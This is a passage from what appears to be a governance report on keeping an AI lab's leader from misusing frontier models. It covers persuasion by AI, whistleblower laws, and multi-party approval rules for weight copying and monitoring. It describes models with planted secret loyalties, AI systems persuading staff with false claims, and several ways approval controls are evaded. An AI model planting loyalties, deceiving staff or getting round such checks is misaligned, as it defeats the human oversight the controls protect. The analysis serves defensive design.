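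A leader can use the threat of foreign spies to justify most of these measures, as the chief executive in the AI Futures scenario did to gain more access. If the government classifies a project, employees without clearance can no longer see its work, and those with clearance risk prison if they tell the public about it. Someone who loses their clearance also loses their job, so leadership may be able to replace an objector without giving its real reason.

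Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to address this threat in September 2026. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and guard against insiders, and to report sabotage or manipulation of their models (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). That would seem to include tampering by a chief executive, but the company itself would write the report.

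Spies may also target leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to the roundup, he resigned on November 12 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and was reinstated 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors. An insider-threat program that exempts the chief executive therefore leaves out one of the people a foreign agency would most like to reach.

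### Persuasion by AI

A leader might also use an AI system to talk staff out of their objections. This would make staff less willing to refuse, and if they believed a false explanation from the system, they would also be less able to see what is happening.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

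The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

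In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later and found that most of the effect on opinions had faded. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations.

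These results are hard to apply to a lab's staff. The participants had volunteered for paid online surveys, were talking to strangers, and had at most £1 at stake. An approver deciding whether to sign an improper order knows the company, can ask colleagues, and may be risking a career. The AI systems' advantage was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. A skeptical colleague might therefore be more persuasive than the AI system. But employees may talk to the lab's AI system every day, and it could tailor its arguments to what they have written. Nobody has tested how much either difference matters in a workplace.

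The fading of persuasion over time matters less to a leader who needs only one signature. An approver who changes her mind ten months after letting him copy the model weights can't undo the copying, although she can still report it. Staff could also use AI to find flaws in a leader's arguments, provided he doesn't control the only good model they have.

### Telling protection from entrenchment

Outsiders usually see a measure taken against staff but not the reason for it. A lab that has caught a spy may be unable to publish its evidence, and a leader who wants to silence an objector can claim the same need for secrecy. Companies also say little about individual dismissals, to protect privacy and avoid lawsuits. A leader may want both to protect security and to silence an objector, because he sincerely believes that anyone who opposes him endangers the company.

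A pattern across many dismissals is more informative than a single dismissal. Suppose 10% of a lab's staff have formally raised a safety concern, and the lab dismisses 20 people. If the dismissals had nothing to do with the concerns, about two of the 20 would have raised one, and the chance of eight or more would be only about 1 in 2,400. Finding eight wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who raise concerns may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but it would justify an investigation. Only the lab has the lists of who raised concerns and who was dismissed, so a director or outside evaluator would have to ask for them.

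Outsiders can also look at how a lab designs each measure.

| Measure | Points to protection | Points to entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Divided information | A director or evaluator can see every project | Only leadership can see how the parts fit together |
| Work by AI agents | Someone independent keeps logs of leaders' requests | Leaders can use agents without logs |
| Confidentiality terms | Staff may always go to the board and regulators | Staff may not mention the terms themselves |
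| Monitoring | It covers executives too | It looks for contact with regulators or journalists |
| Dismissal | An independent director reviews cases where the person had raised a concern | The manager whom the person criticized decides alone |
| National security | An outside agency confirms the threat | Only leadership has seen the evidence |
| AI persuasion | Staff can question a system that leadership doesn't control | The lab's system won't argue against leadership |

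Timing can also help show whether security is the real reason for restricting access. A lab that tightens access for everyone the week after a theft is probably responding to the theft, but the theft may be an excuse if the lab tightens access only for the team that has just complained to the board.

Preventing theft rarely requires a lab to stop its staff from talking to directors or regulators, who can keep a secret. A ban on talking to them is therefore harder to justify than a ban on talking to the press or rivals.

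### Who the law protects in California

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. The law defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (*Labor Code section 1107*, Public.Law).

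Nobody yet knows how many people this covers. People who evaluate models for dangers have a strong claim, while accountants and technicians who replace GPUs probably don't qualify. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that information-security staff might qualify, because one type of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, although a court could limit coverage to a lab's safety team.

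The law does not protect contractors. Early drafts covered them, along with board members and all employees, but legislators narrowed the coverage in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi, whose group Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the companies were worried about insiders revealing trade secrets. That worry is reasonable for disclosures to the press but weaker here, because Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* lists only California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company as recipients of a protected report. US laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads do protect contractors.

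Covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition of such a danger also excludes cyberattacks and thefts that a person directs a model to commit. It was written for models that escape control, so it fits poorly when a model does exactly what the chief executive asks. A model with a secret loyalty might count as deceiving its developer to get around controls, but a court would first have to decide whether "developer" means the company or the person running it.

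FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* confirms that every lab employee, covered or not, keeps the right under California's general whistleblower law to report violations of the law, including SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A technician on the lab's own payroll could therefore report that the lab was breaking its framework, which may be easier to show than a danger to 50 lives.

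SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports and to update the person who made a report every month. Officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, except for anyone the report implicates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the board without going through him, provided the staff who run the channel don't tell him.

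The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic took in that much about every seven seconds, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger deterrent, because she can seek damages and a court order, and the company may have to prove that it would have acted the same way without her report. But San Francisco Public Press notes that the law doesn't mention the loss of shares, which was the threat at OpenAI.

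### Europe and Congress

European law covers more kinds of workers. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. Whistleblowers can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

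To be protected under European law, staff need reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and a model that a leader keeps for himself might never get there. A technician working for a lab in California could also find it hard to rely on European law, and Google DeepMind's London staff depend on the UK's whistleblower law.

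The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. That standard is much easier to meet than California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

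Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not settled by mid-November. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

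Commentators disagree about whether Grassley's bill would protect contractors. Legal 500 says it covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say the defense amendment added them. The exact wording will matter to technicians and guards, because most of those at a lab's rented sites are employees of another company, not independent contractors.

Congress could also replace the state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft House package would, for three years, override state rules on how companies build AI models, and that the office of one of its two authors says it would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The draft has its own whistleblower protections. The effect on a lab's staff would depend on whether the final version protects more people than the state laws it replaces.

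## Rules that require several people to approve

Whistleblower laws protect people who report an improper order, often after someone has carried it out. A rule that several people must approve an action works earlier, because the leader can't go ahead until they agree. When technical or physical means enforce such a rule, it is called multi-party authorization. How much safety a second approver adds depends heavily on who picks the approvers. In several experiments, people who decided together behaved worse than people who decided alone.

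### From request to record

Suppose an engineer needs to copy model weights to a new data center. With multi-party authorization, the process would go roughly like this:

1. She submits a request that names the exact files, the destination and the time she needs.
2. She gives a reason that someone can check, such as the date the new building opens.
3. Two people who work neither for her nor for each other decide separately.
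4. If both agree, the system gives her access for a few hours and then ends it automatically.
5. The system adds the request, the reason and both decisions to a permanent record, even if someone refused.

A single approval would give her access for good if it had no time limit, and if refusals weren't recorded, she could keep asking until she found two people who agreed.

A related rule, separation of duties, divides a process so that no one person controls all its stages. One team might choose the training data, a second run the training and a third test the model. A lab can use both rules, for example by requiring two approvals within each team.

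Engineers call a rule *k* of *n* when any *k* people from a group of *n* can approve a request. To block a request, *n* − *k* + 1 of them must refuse, which is two people under a two-of-three rule and nine under a two-of-ten rule.

A lab can also build the rule into a digital key, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The lab draws a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line through their points to find where it meets the axis. One holder can't, because many different lines pass through any one point. To require three holders, the lab uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, in which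 numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that one point gives no hint of the key.

Once the holders of a split key have combined their parts, anyone who copies the whole key no longer needs the holders. A split key also protects the weights only in storage, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The lab therefore still needs approvals for access to the machines that run the model.

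### What a lab could put behind the rule

Approvers need different information for each kind of action, and each leaves a gap.

| Action | What approvers should see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Files, destination and time limit | A second copy, made later at the destination |
| Using a model without safeguards | User, purpose and a log of the conversation | What the user does with the answers |
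| Changing training data or rewards | The exact change and who wants it | A hidden effect of innocent-looking data |
| Switching off monitoring | Which monitors, for how long, and proof of the reason | Anything that happens while the monitors are off |
| Allocating a lot of computing power | The job's owner, code and data | Many small jobs that each stay under the limit |

Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve releasing a model, changing a dataset or updating the filters that remove harmful training examples. The filters matter because an attacker who swaps in a weaker one doesn't need to touch the data. Banerjee and Aarne also want someone independent to verify that the released model is the one the approvers accepted.

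Forethought suggests a way to detect tampering with a model's weights. Immediately after training, the lab computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. It stores copies of the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly checks the model in use against them. This catches later tampering, but not a secret loyalty the model acquired during training, because the fingerprint is taken afterwards. Fingerprints are also little help during training, when the weights change constantly.

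For training itself, Forethought relies more on separation of duties. It wants different human teams to control different stages of development, even once AI systems can do all the work, and several people to review all the code. In the earlier case of a lab with 4,000 employees, the chief executive could slip extra examples into the last stage of training because he needed nobody's approval. If one team controlled the data and another the training, he would need help from both.

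Approval rules are harder to apply to models without safeguards. Technical staff often fine-tune models, which means training them a little further, and any such run could remove the safeguards. If every run needed two signatures, the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. A lab could require approval only for its most capable models and let researchers experiment freely on smaller ones. It could also avoid making a version without safeguards, which Forethought considers the more fundamental solution.

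### What labs have adopted

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to the most important systems. An employee would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to a vault that needs two people with two keys. It said large technology companies already worked this way and thought even small labs could adopt the practice. Anthropic was adopting the controls itself and suggested that governments require AI suppliers to use them.

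The coworker in that design protects a lab well against a thief or a careless engineer, but less well against the chief executive, because the coworker works for him.

Labs have since adopted parts of the idea. In 2024, OpenAI described an access system that could require several approvals for sensitive resources and end access after a set time. In 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among its ASL-3 protections. In these public accounts, neither lab specifies who may approve a request from an executive. Anthropic has called for controls that bind the chief executive, but only as a recommendation.

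Anthropic's current Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on October 19, 2026, emphasizes records and verification more than approvals. The company aims to have its planned central logs in place by January 2027. It has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers its models give in normal service come from a specific set of weights. Approvers could use this to check whether the model they accepted is the one running. The roadmap's headline goals don't include a new approval rule, although the public version leaves out some details that might help attackers. Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees and the board.

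Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its July 1, 2027 target for a broad set of security improvements.

Anthropic requires joint approval for one kind of decision. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the rule as it stood in the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. If the company's case for going ahead rests partly on how little its model adds to existing dangers, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the risk report. These approvers don't work for the chief executive, but they approve a published risk assessment and wouldn't see a request to copy weights or change a dataset.

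### Two approvers, or any two of ten

Suppose each approver has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of yielding to pressure from the leader. If the lab assigns two approvers and they decide independently, the chance that both yield is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Suppose a leader needs two approvals and can ask any of ten people, each of whom independently has a 30% chance of yielding. The chance that nobody will yield is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and the chance that exactly one will is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or 12.1%. The leader can therefore get both approvals about 85% of the time.

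Labs have a legitimate reason to keep a large pool of approvers, since some will be asleep or on holiday when a request comes in. In the table, each approver is assumed to be able to answer within an hour 80% of the time.

| Rule | Enough approvers would yield | Enough can answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two assigned people | 9% | 64% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 94% |
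| Any two of five | 47% | 99% |
| Any two of ten | 85% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is both safer and quicker than requiring it from two of three, so a lab that adds approvers to cover for absences should also raise the number of approvals required.

The 85% also depends on refusals having no consequences for the leader. If the first person to refuse tells a director, who stops the project, then the first two people he asks must both give in, and his chance falls back to 9%. If people who refuse report him only half the time, his chance is about 21%. Sending every refusal automatically to someone outside leadership would therefore protect the lab about as well as assigning the approvers, without the delays.

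All these figures are correct only if approvers decide independently, but approvers may share a manager, hear the same cover story or consult the same AI system. The chance that two assigned approvers both yield is the chance that the first yields, multiplied by the chance that the second yields once the first has. If each would yield 30% of the time alone, but seeing the first approver's signature raises the second's chance to 60%, both yield 18% of the time. If the second always follows the first, both yield 30% of the time and the second adds no protection.

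### What people do when they decide together

Even 30% may not be the worst case. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested a common anti-corruption rule, that two officials must decide together, on 192 people in Munich. One player could send a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or return the favor. Returning the favor cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders.

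In some groups, two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If they disagreed after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. If two officials had each decided independently at that rate, both would have agreed to about 6% of deals. Deals with two officials succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Deciding together must have made the officials more willing, because if they had merely copied each other, they would still have agreed to only about 25% of deals. Schickora analyzed their chat messages and concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others.

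Results from other bribery experiments are less consistent. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared groups with individuals in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt, both as bribers and as officials. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the approval rule to bribers rather than officials. It had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This is some reason to require two people to make a sensitive request, as well as two to approve it.

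Weisel and Shalvi, in *Corrupt Collaboration*, studied lying in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs in the main test reported a match 81.5% of the time, while people who played both roles alone did so 54.9% of the time.

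Their results also show how far from independent two partners can be. In the main test, a quarter of the first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and half of the second players reported a match in all 20. If these behaviors had been unrelated, 12.5% of pairs would have shown both. Instead, 25% did, because every first player who always reported a six had a partner who always reported a match. There were only five such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a follow-up in Britain found a similar pattern. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that another team's replication of the main test found a similar but smaller effect.

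When the second player earned a flat €1, reported matches fell by about half, to 41.5%. Some people therefore lied only to benefit their partner, but far fewer than when they shared the gain.

The people in these experiments played for small sums, and nobody would fire or prosecute them for cheating. An approver at a lab who signs an improper request may gain nothing and could lose her career. But the experiments rarely included a superior who could punish a refusal, so they may understate the pressure on approvers to sign. They are therefore better evidence about how to design an approval rule than about how often one would fail.

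The leader shouldn't set the approvers' bonuses or give them shares in the project they are judging. The approvers should also record their decisions before they talk to each other. In Schickora's experiment, officials had a chat and a second vote before a veto took effect, so someone who first chose honestly could still change her mind. Approvers should be able to discuss the decision afterwards, since one may know something the other doesn't, provided the first refusal stays on the record.

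### The two-person rule and the president

The best-known rule of this kind is that the US armed forces don't leave anyone alone with a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevents a rogue officer or a thief with one key from launching a missile.

The two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons doesn't bind the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers who carry out the order check that it is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

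There is a serious argument for letting a president decide alone, because there might be only minutes to respond to an attack, and an enemy who knew that several people had to agree might try to kill or confuse one of them. Few decisions at a lab are that urgent. Copying model weights or changing a training run can nearly always wait an hour for several people to approve it.

An AI lab could easily copy the nuclear system in a way that restrains its staff but not its chief executive. Suppose two administrators must both confirm any transfer of weights, but they are instructed to accept an order from the chief executive as sufficient reason. The rule would stop either administrator from stealing the weights alone, but it wouldn't restrain the chief executive, because they would only be confirming that he had given the order. To restrain him, the administrators need the authority to judge whether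 the transfer should happen, and the system must treat his requests like anyone else's.

### Ways around the rule

Approvers can stop reading the requests they approve. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers silently approved about twice as many changes as before. If an approver examines only 20% of requests and refuses 70% of the improper ones she examines, she lets through 86% of improper requests. Two such approvers, acting independently, would both approve 74% of improper requests, compared with 9% if they both examined every request.

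Approvers may also have a social reason to be lax. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave people a task on which they could cheat for money, with a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. Approvers who sign quickly will probably be more popular with their colleagues than those who ask for the underlying records.

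A thorough check can also look like a waste of time if it deters insiders from cheating, because it then finds nothing. Anthropic used to examine a representative sample of its late-stage training data and rewards to see whether they fitted its published principles. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat again found nothing. Stopping was a sensible use of staff time if the aim was to find mistakes, but less clearly so if the aim was to deter insiders. Planted test requests, like the test changes for reviewers, would show whether staff who report no cheating are actually looking for it.

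If requiring several approvals delays work, leaders have a respectable reason to weaken the rule. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these controls slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Forethought makes a similar point, and thinks controls that impose little burden are also more likely to survive when someone wants to remove them. A lab can save time by requiring approval for a hundred important actions a month instead of ten thousand minor ones.

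Rules that require several approvals need an exception for emergencies, which a leader can abuse. One answer is to let any authorized person stop work alone but require several people to start it. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have shut down its training service at once in July 2026, but it would have needed a second approval to restart it. Switching off a monitor should count as starting something, because it makes new actions possible. If staff must open a system without the usual approvals, their access should expire within hours and a director should hear about it immediately.

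The people who run the approval software are another weak point. If one administrator can add names to the list of approvers, the leader needs only that administrator's cooperation, and his chance of success goes from 9% back to 30%. A change to the list should need at least as many approvals as the most sensitive action it controls. Someone other than the administrators should keep the record, so that an administrator who bypasses the rule can't also hide the evidence.

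Forethought proposes having a team try to break the system by gaining access to a model without safeguards and by planting a secret loyalty in a model. To test whether the rules can restrain leadership, the most useful exercise would begin with a convincing order from the chief executive, because a team that only plays outside hackers would never find out whether the approvers can refuse their boss.

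A leader who appoints the approvers can replace those who refuse. Suppose a request needs two approvers, each with a 30% chance of yielding, and he can replace each of them once. He then has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7^2) of filling any one post with someone who yields, and a 26% chance of doing so for both. With unlimited replacements he will eventually succeed. The original approvers should therefore remain assigned to a request until they decide it, even if they lose their jobs first.

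Finally, the company can repeal the rule. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar protections, and Anthropic explained the change openly and kept its existing protections. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Still, the change shows that even a careful company can withdraw its best-known safety promise, and a less careful one could drop an internal approval rule without announcing it.

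A waiting period would help stop a leader from getting around an approval rule by repealing it. If the repeal takes effect only after 60 days, and the directors and all staff hear about it on the first day, a leader who wants to act sooner gains nothing by repealing the rule.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to reduce the danger, partly because they become harder to remove as they become established, and partly because some leaders may only think of seizing power when they see a clear opportunity.

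### Who should name the approvers

The strongest defense against most of these tactics is to let someone other than the leader choose the approvers, though each alternative to the leader has its own weakness.

| Who names the approvers | How a leader might get around them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Appoint people who will agree | No protection against him |
| The board | Win over the directors or keep them uninformed | Directors may lack time and technical knowledge |
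| A regulator | Put political pressure on the agency | The government could block work for its own reasons |
| Another company | Offer it a valuable deal, or stop needing it | It may be a rival or depend on the lab for income |

Requiring board approval is the easiest place to start, since it needs no new law. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic promise to get its board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a fairly small burden. The board would also have to approve private use of the most capable systems, which a deployment rule wouldn't cover. The directors couldn't handle every request to copy weights, so they could appoint two or three technical experts, whom only they can dismiss, to review those requests. The directors would then vote only on the largest decisions.

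A regulator would be harder for a leader to remove. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, drew on seven US systems for enforcing security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compared four ways to get AI developers to adopt stronger security:

- Congress could require high-risk developers to meet security standards, which a new federal institute would enforce through inspections and the power to suspend operations.
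- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its standards.
- The industry could certify its own members and publicly withdraw certificates from those that break the rules.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with help from the government.

Mitch and colleagues expect the mandatory standards to achieve the most security and the widest compliance, but also to burden companies most. Purchasing rules cover only developers that want government business. Certification gives companies weaker reasons to take part, and self-regulation weaker still. The study deals with security in general, so it doesn't settle who should approve a particular training run. But a multi-party rule would be easiest to repeal if a company adopted it by itself, and hardest if a federal institute could inspect it.

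A regulator could check that the rule exists and works without approving any requests itself. That would avoid much of the delay and keep officials out of the lab's daily decisions. For a few actions, such as private access to a model without safeguards, the regulator might also name one of the approvers. This would give officials a veto they might abuse, especially in a dispute with the lab. But a veto can only block actions, so officials couldn't use it to order the lab to build a model that serves the government.

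Forethought prefers contracts as a practical first step. A contract between a lab and a government could let each side veto especially dangerous projects. A cloud company could similarly hold one of the keys that unlock the weights on its machines. This would add an approver with a different employer and different career worries, so the two approvers' decisions would be closer to independent, as the 9% figure assumes. Embedded evaluators could also serve as approvers, though approving a lab's work would make it harder for them to judge that work impartially afterwards.

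An outside veto may last only as long as the leader needs the outsider. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. By 1948 the United States could build the weapons without British scientists, and that year Britain gave up its veto in an arrangement that offered it some technical information. Once a lab has built enough data centers of its own, it may make a similar offer to a cloud company that holds a key to its weights.
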